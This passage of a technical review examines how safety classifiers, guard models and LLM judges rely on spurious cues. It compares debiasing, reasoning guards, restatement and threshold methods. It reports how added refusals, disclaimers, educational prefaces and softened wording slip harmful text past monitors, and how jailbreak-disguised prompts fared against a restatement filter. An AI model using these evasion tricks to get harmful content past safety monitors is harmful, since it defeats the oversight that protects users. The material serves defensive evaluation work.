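A network can also learn a feature and lose it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore retrained a classifier on selected features from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs of requests. This was much like last-layer retraining, since each probe was a new linear classifier fitted to unchanged activations. The two sides of those pairs still differed in wording, so a dataset that balances one cue can contain others.

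### Results on CivilComments

Liu and colleagues reported both average and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. They used 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, later compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, with and without labels for the cue. The three studies tuned their models differently, so the figures are best compared within a column:

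| Method | Average, Liu | Worst group, Liu | Worst group, Idrissi | Worst group, Yang (cue labelled) | Worst group, Yang (no cue labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6% | 57.4% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 91.1% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% |
| Drawing equally from groups | – | – | 72.0% | 73.3% | 61.0% |
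| Discarding to equal size | – | – | 71.8% | – | – |
| Last-layer retraining | – | – | – | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| IRM | – | – | – | 63.2% | – |

In Liu and colleagues' test, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points. Average accuracy is not very informative here because about 89% of the training comments are non-toxic. On a similar test set, a classifier that never flagged anything would have about the same average accuracy as group DRO did.

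When the cue was labelled, sampling equally from each group did at least as well as group DRO in both comparisons of the two methods. Last-layer retraining was slightly worse, and IRM did no better than ordinary training.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with the cue. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced only the toxic and non-toxic labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.5%. That is more than half the gain from balancing all the groups, although label balancing leaves the identity cue's correlation unchanged. Yang and colleagues also classify CivilComments as having uneven labels and rare identities rather than a strong spurious correlation. The dataset is therefore weaker evidence about misleading cues than its frequent use as a benchmark might suggest.

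Precision, the share of items given a label that actually have it, can also fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. On one set of chest X-rays, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% to 75.7% while worst-case precision fell from 37.6% to 28.2%. A harm classifier with a similar trade-off would catch more of the harmful text that is gently worded, but it would also raise more false alarms.

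### Correcting labels on toxic tweets

An early test on toxic language found that better labels helped more than a better objective. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labelled toxic. They trained some classifiers with Learned-Mixin, a version of the product of experts, alongside a model that used only the cue. The cue was either swearing or the tweet's estimated dialect. They trained another classifier on only the hardest-to-learn third of the tweets.

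The researchers also tried correcting labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into what the paper calls white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation of a tweet labeled toxic as non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, answered with a method related to IRM. One network, the generator, selects a few words from the tweet. Two others then predict the label from those words, and one of them also receives the environment, such as the tweet's dialect. The generator minimises

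L = L₁ + L_short + λ max(0, L₁ − L₂)

L₁ is the loss of the predictor that receives only the selected words, L₂ is the loss of the predictor that also receives the environment, and L_short keeps the selection short and mostly unbroken. If adding the dialect improves the prediction of the label, the selected words mean different things in different dialects, and the last term pushes the generator to select other words.

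The table shows F1 scores and the false-positive rates on three kinds of tweet. The first five rows come from Zhou and colleagues and the last three from Chuang and colleagues, who used a smaller model:

| Training method | F1 | Tweets with swearing | Tweets naming a minority | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (larger model) | 92.3 | 64.7% | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| Cue-only model, swearing | 85.6 | 43.7% | 14.0% | – |
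| Cue-only model, dialect | 92.3 | – | – | 16.1% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 92.6 | 62.0% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | – | – | 12.7% |
| Ordinary (smaller model) | 91.7 | 63.4% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Invariant rationales, word lists | 91.0 | 61.1% | 3.4% | 19.6% |
| Invariant rationales, dialect | 91.0 | 57.9% | 3.4% | 14.0% |

Correcting labels gave the lowest false-positive rate on African American English. But the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, so Zhou and colleagues also tested the classifiers on tweets by users who had reported their race. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users, a gap of 5.4 points. Correcting the labels reduced the gap to 3.7 points, and the best of the other methods reduced it to 4.3. This comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

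Zhou and colleagues offered their relabelling as a proof of concept and warned against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English. They recommended recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

Invariant rationales more than halved the false-positive rate on tweets that named a minority, and reduced overall accuracy less than the cue-only model for swearing did. Part of the improvement came from flagging fewer tweets. On tweets that named a minority, the F1 score fell from 90.1 to about 86 even though false positives became rarer, so the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling did better on dialect, and suggest combining the two methods.

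The researchers also tried deleting every word on their lists of swear words and identity terms. The false-positive rate on tweets that had named a minority rose from 8.4% to 18.3%. They suspect that no list can cover every word that carries the bias.

### Unknown cues, several cues and wrong labels

All these methods lose much of their advantage without some information about the cue. In Yang and colleagues' test without cue labels, group DRO, JTT and equal sampling all did worse than ordinary training on CivilComments. Across their datasets, no form of balancing helped with kinds of examples that were missing from the training data.

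Developers can at least avoid choosing a model by its overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when to stop training that don't require cue labels. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy on CivilComments an average of 13.7 points below the best achievable. Stopping when accuracy on the worse of the two labels was highest left it only 3.2 points below. For a harm classifier, this means tracking whichever is lower, recall on harmful texts or accuracy on harmless ones. A classifier could still do well on both measures while failing on a small group of harmful or harmless texts.

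Changes to the training objectives of newer guards have also depended on knowing what to vary. Pinneri and Louizos varied phrasing, and Karne varied explicitness. Language models could make the necessary cue labels easier to produce, however. Developers could use explicitness scores like those in Karne's study to sort a guard's training set into groups, though any errors the scoring models made would affect the grouping.

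**Several cues at once** create too many groups. Ten cues, each present or absent, and two labels make 2,048 groups, so a training set of 100,000 texts would average 49 per group. Many groups would be empty, and the largest group loss would often come from a handful of odd texts. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues could not apply group DRO to their 16 overlapping groups, so they used four, defined by toxicity and by whether a comment mentioned any identity. A classifier trained this way can do well on comments about common identities and still fail on comments about a rare one.

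Reducing reliance on one cue can also increase reliance on another. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the cue-only model for swearing reduced false alarms on tweets with swear words but raised them from 10.2% to 14.0% on tweets naming a minority. When Chuang and colleagues used word lists to define the environments, false alarms on African American English rose from 16.9% to 19.6%.

Labelling errors can make these objectives focus on the wrong examples. Suppose 10% of the labels in one small group are wrong at random. A classifier that does not memorise them cannot reduce that group's average loss below 0.33. If every other group reaches 0.05, group DRO will keep concentrating on the mislabelled group, even though the classifier has nothing left to learn from it. JTT has a similar problem because it counts a correct verdict on a mislabelled text as an error and gives that text extra weight.

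In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), Nanda, Gowal and Uesato tested whether a small set of better labels could help. They kept the human labels for 5% of a large set of Civil Comments texts and used labels from a neural network for the rest. Training on all the comments and then on only the human-labelled ones gave the best AUROC, 0.949. Training on either the human-labelled comments alone or the whole mixture gave about 0.943.

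The training method hardly affected bias. Nanda and colleagues paired non-toxic comments that mentioned an identity with non-toxic comments that did not, and counted how often each classifier gave the first a higher toxicity score. An unbiased classifier would do so half the time. Every model did so about 68% of the time, including the one trained only on human labels, which was the least biased by a small margin. The human labels may have been biased too, and none of these training methods could have detected that.

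## Changing how a trained classifier is used

Many teams cannot retrain the classifier they use, often because another company runs it. They also cannot switch off parts of it, which researchers have done to make guards less sensitive to refusals. But they can change a judge's instructions, reword a text before classifying it, move the threshold or add another classifier.

### Two grading prompts for the same judge

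Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the same replies with two grading prompts. In the general prompt, they asked whether the reply refused and whether it gave useful help with the harmful request. They told the model to judge content, not tone, and to treat a reply as unsafe if it starts by refusing but then supplies the details. In the strict prompt, which was much shorter, they told the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to check only for specific, convincing and usable harmful content.

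Adding a refusal to harmful replies flipped 19.9% of the model's correct verdicts to "safe" with the general prompt, compared with 1.7% with the strict prompt. The flip rate fell from 4.8% to zero for a remark about ethics and from 2.8% to zero for a disclaimer.

GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies with both prompts, so most of the error came from how it reached its verdict, not from what it could recognise. The general prompt already included a warning about the cue, so a warning alone was not enough. Zhou and colleagues did not test which difference between the prompts mattered. Both required a verdict on refusal, but only the general prompt made refusal a separate question, which may have given the added sentence more weight.

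The strict prompt had little effect on errors in the other direction. A closing lecture about danger changed 2.3% of correct verdicts on refusals under the strict prompt and 0.4% under the general prompt. A misleading offer of information changed 1.1% under the strict prompt and 1.9% under the general prompt. Each difference amounts to a few replies.

The prompt also affected which chat model looked safest. With the general prompt, Vicuna ranked first of four models and GPT-4 third. With the strict prompt, GPT-4 ranked first and Vicuna last. Neither ranking was stable when the researchers resampled the replies. Still, two papers that use the same judge with different prompts could reach different conclusions.

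A judge's instructions can also introduce a spurious cue. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that inspect the work of AI agents. Telling a judge that a certain kind of failure was present moved its verdict far more than asking it to check for that failure, especially if the claim seemed to come from an expert. The claim had about twice as much effect in the judge's main instructions or in a final message as in the middle of the agent's record. These judges assessed the quality of agents' work, not harm, but a grading prompt that hints at the answer could bias a safety judge in the same way.

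### Guards that reason over a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which works this way, was affected much less by added phrases than by soft wording. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, no addition changed more than 1.2% of the smaller version's correct verdicts, which is below its noise floor. In Karne's tests, the larger version flagged 76% of blunt requests but only 59% of indirect ones.

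The two studies used different policies and different kinds of text, so their figures are not directly comparable. A plausible reason for the contrast is that adding a refusal to a harmful reply leaves the harmful content in place for the guard to detect, whereas softening a request removes the plain statement of its aim, which the guard must then infer. A policy that defines which aims are harmful still doesn't specify what a vague request means.

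The choice of policy made some difference. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened, the guard let through 153 with a policy based on Llama Guard's categories and 172 with one based on WildGuard's.

Written reasoning may not be what protected gpt-oss-safeguard from added phrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the same general prompt and had a limit of 16 output tokens, too few for any reasoning, yet the added refusal changed only 0.4% of its correct verdicts.

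OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) measured how well models apply several policies at once, counting a text as correct only if every verdict on it was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. Training the model to follow policies helped, but it still made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts.

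OpenAI recommends this kind of guard for new or nuanced harms, risks with few labelled examples, and uses where delay matters less. The guard is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own internal version checks, and sometimes runs the check in the background while the user continues.

A fast first stage can reintroduce reliance on spurious cues. Suppose it forwards 60% of gently worded harmful texts, and the reasoning guard catches 90% of those. The system then catches 54%, and even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 60%. Lowering the first stage's threshold would help, but the reasoning guard would then have more texts to check. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a single model that contains both stages and, in one mode, reasons at length only about escalated cases. A cue that produced a confident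 "safe" at the quick stage could cause the same problem there.

### Whether written reasoning improves accuracy

To isolate the effect of reasoning, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained the same small Llama model in two ways on 127,465 examples. One version learned to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The paper repeated this with T5, an older and smaller language model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard that gives an immediate verdict with a separate reasoning guard, on text and images.

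| Comparison | Verdict only | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same Llama model, average F1 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Same T5 model, average F1 | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| Different guards, harmful replies, F1 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Different guards, harmful requests, F1 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Different guards, recall at 1% false positives | 44.8% | 10.1% |

The Llama result is the most informative, because only the reasoning differed. The reasoning guard's lead on requests came mostly from images. On text alone, the two guards scored within a point of each other.

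The gap in recall at 1% false positives is much larger. Na attributes it to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank the difficult cases poorly. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also found that reasoning can raise accuracy but lower recall at low false-positive rates. But the guards in Na's recall comparison had different designs, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

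These results do not settle whether reasoning helps against misleading cues. Na used standard benchmarks, where alarming words and harmful labels usually go together, so two guards could have the same F1 score even if only one relied on the words. The guards were also small, and a larger model might reason better.

The extra computation, delay and memory use are easier to establish. Na estimates that reasoning takes about 100 times as much computation on text, and measured a delay about 150 times as long in the comparison that included images. Islam and Surdeanu report that GuardReasoner, a family of reasoning guards, needs up to 78 GB of graphics memory. Delay is a particular problem when a guard checks replies, because users may read a harmful answer before the verdict arrives.

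### Reasoning that follows the cue

A guard's reasoning may justify a verdict the model has already reached. When Na had a guard write its reasoning several times for the same text and took the majority verdict, only about 5% of verdicts changed. A probe also measured nearly the same confidence in the verdict early in the reasoning as at the end. If a cue has already led the guard to the wrong verdict, such reasoning will justify that verdict. This may be why an added refusal could still mislead the GuardReasoner models.

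Studies of judges in other tasks show cues appearing in the explanations themselves:

- *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that cues about length and confidence changed both the verdicts and the written reasons for identical summaries.
- In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that preferred an answer with citations described it as better supported or easier to verify. The paper warns that such explanations do not prove what caused the preference.
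- *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) attached plausible explanations to wrong answers. On average, 14 judges rejected about 13 percentage points fewer of them. For two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejections rose instead.

The last study also tested empty explanations, which gave no support for the answer. Judges accepted 10% of answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when these came with an empty explanation, and 36% to 39% when they came with a plausible one. The content of the explanation therefore mattered more than its presence. A harmful reply that includes an argument that it is safe might mislead a judge in a similar way, but the study did not test this.

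Operators also cannot assume that a guard's reasoning describes their policy accurately. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can invent content in its reasoning that does not match the policy it was given.

One defence in *Faithful or Fabricated?* requires the judge to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the text, before scoring anything, and then to base its scores only on those notes. A safety judge could list any passages that give usable help in the same way before deciding whether the reply is harmful. This should work better against an added disclaimer than against euphemism, where no single passage states the harm.

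### Restating a text before classifying it

An operator can also have a language model restate each request plainly and then classify the restatement. In Karne's results, Llama Guard 3's flag rate was 62 percentage points higher for direct requests than for indirect ones, so perfect restatements could raise the flag rate for indirect requests by up to roughly that much. The plainer wording might also raise the scores of harmless texts, so the operator would need to set a new threshold using restated harmless texts.

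Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, tested a system of this kind. A language model writes five direct versions of each prompt. Its instructions forbid it to add new aims or to weaken a harmful one. Four small chat models then score the original and each restatement from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version:

Sᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + sᵢ₃ + sᵢ₄)/4

If any version averages 6 or more, the system blocks the prompt. If all six average below 3, it passes the original unchanged. Otherwise, it compares the original's score with the mean score of the five restatements. If that mean is higher, it sends the highest-scoring restatement to the chat model with a safety warning. If not, it sends the original with a warning.

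Suppose a harmful request wrapped in a story scores 2.5, and its restatements score 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5. The request would pass on its original score alone, but the last restatement's score of 6.5 gets it blocked.

The researchers took 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, disguised them with three jailbreak methods, and counted how often the system prevented a harmful answer. They also measured how often it refused 300 harmless prompts from a difficult part of OR-Bench:

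| Chat model being protected | Attacks stopped, full system | Attacks stopped, no restatement | Harmless prompts refused, full system | Harmless prompts refused, no restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, "uncensored" version | 91.4% | 50.7% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 64.5% | 12.0% | 16.5% |

Restatement stopped many more attacks without increasing refusals of harmless prompts. Part of the gain came from the chat model rather than from better classification, because the chat model could refuse a plainly worded request that the system had passed on to it.

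The results also depended heavily on the settings. The system refused 8% of harmless prompts with five restatements but 24% with only one. This is surprising, since each extra restatement gives a harmless prompt another chance to reach the blocking score. Adding a fifth scoring model lowered the share of attacks stopped from 85% to 66% for one jailbreak method and raised refusals of harmless prompts to 32%. Wang and colleagues chose the best settings using the same kind of attack as in their main results, so the gain could be smaller on new data.

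A restatement can also change what a text means. In the earlier quiz example, a lighthouse keeper reads a parrot the answers to Thursday's quiz. Restating this as "A lighthouse keeper tells a parrot about a quiz" omits the answers, which are the harmful part. If the quiz exists only in the story, restating the text as "Here are the answers to Thursday's quiz" removes the fictional context and makes a harmless text look harmful. The model has to identify which context matters before it can restate the text, and that is often the hardest part of the classification.

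Checking the restatements, as Karne did, would catch some of these errors, but a live filter would have to run this check on every message or accept the errors. The system by Wang and colleagues already needs five restatements and 24 scores for each prompt.

### Combining the scores of several paraphrases

An operator can also score several ordinary paraphrases of a text and combine the scores. Pinneri and Louizos used the mean, the median and a more cautious value as training targets, but an operator could use any of the three to reach a verdict without retraining the classifier.

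The choice of rule matters when the scores differ. Suppose five paraphrases have harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum would flag the text, but the mean of 0.3 and the median of 0.2 would not. The maximum also produces more false alarms. If each of five paraphrases of a harmless text had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one being flagged would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

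Averaging a classifier's scores across paraphrases of a request reduces errors that vary between paraphrases, such as a strong reaction to an unusual word. It does not help if every paraphrase keeps the same misleading cue. Five indirect versions of a harmful request could all get low scores, so the paraphrases need to vary in explicitness as well as vocabulary.

### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold needs no extra model, but it trades missed harmful texts for false alarms. Karne varied the thresholds of several monitors and counted how many of the 344 softened requests each one let through:

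| Monitor | 1% of ordinary prompts flagged | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 177 | 133 | 80 | 39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 164 | 103 | 85 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 208 | 130 | 93 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 209 | 160 | 107 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 309 | 294 | 272 |

The first increase in the false alarm rate helped WildGuard the most. Raising the rate from 1% to 2% let it catch 44 more requests. Raising it from 5% to 10% let it catch another 41, or about eight for each extra percentage point.

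### Why two classifiers can miss the same texts

Adding a second classifier helps only if it catches texts that the first one misses. Suppose detectors A and B each have a recall of 50%, and the operator flags a text if either detector does. The share of harmful texts that gets through is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the misses are independent, B misses half of the texts that A misses. The share that gets through is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the pair catches 75%. If B misses everything that A misses, the share is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and adding B does not help.

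A shared cue puts the result between these figures. Suppose half of the harmful texts use harsh wording and half use gentle wording. Each detector catches 90% of the harsh texts and 10% of the gentle ones, so its overall recall is still 50%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, both detectors miss 1% of the harsh texts and 81% of the gentle ones. That is 41% of all the harmful texts, so together the detectors catch 59%, well short of 75%.

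If B instead caught 90% of the gentle texts and 10% of the harsh ones, the pair would catch 91% of each half. An operator should therefore look for a detector with different weaknesses, even if its overall recall is no higher.

Karne found that combining monitors usually caught no more of the softened requests than the best single monitor at the same false-positive rate. Karne also found that most pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would by chance.

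Combining safety judges could work better when they have different weaknesses. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, an educational preface changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on harmful replies but only three of GPT-4o-mini's. If an operator flagged a reply whenever either judge did, the preface could hide at most three of the replies that both had caught without it. An added refusal changed 23 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts and 58 of GPT-4o-mini's, so it could hide up to 23 such replies. The operator would also have to accept both judges' false alarms, or raise their thresholds and lose some of the gain.
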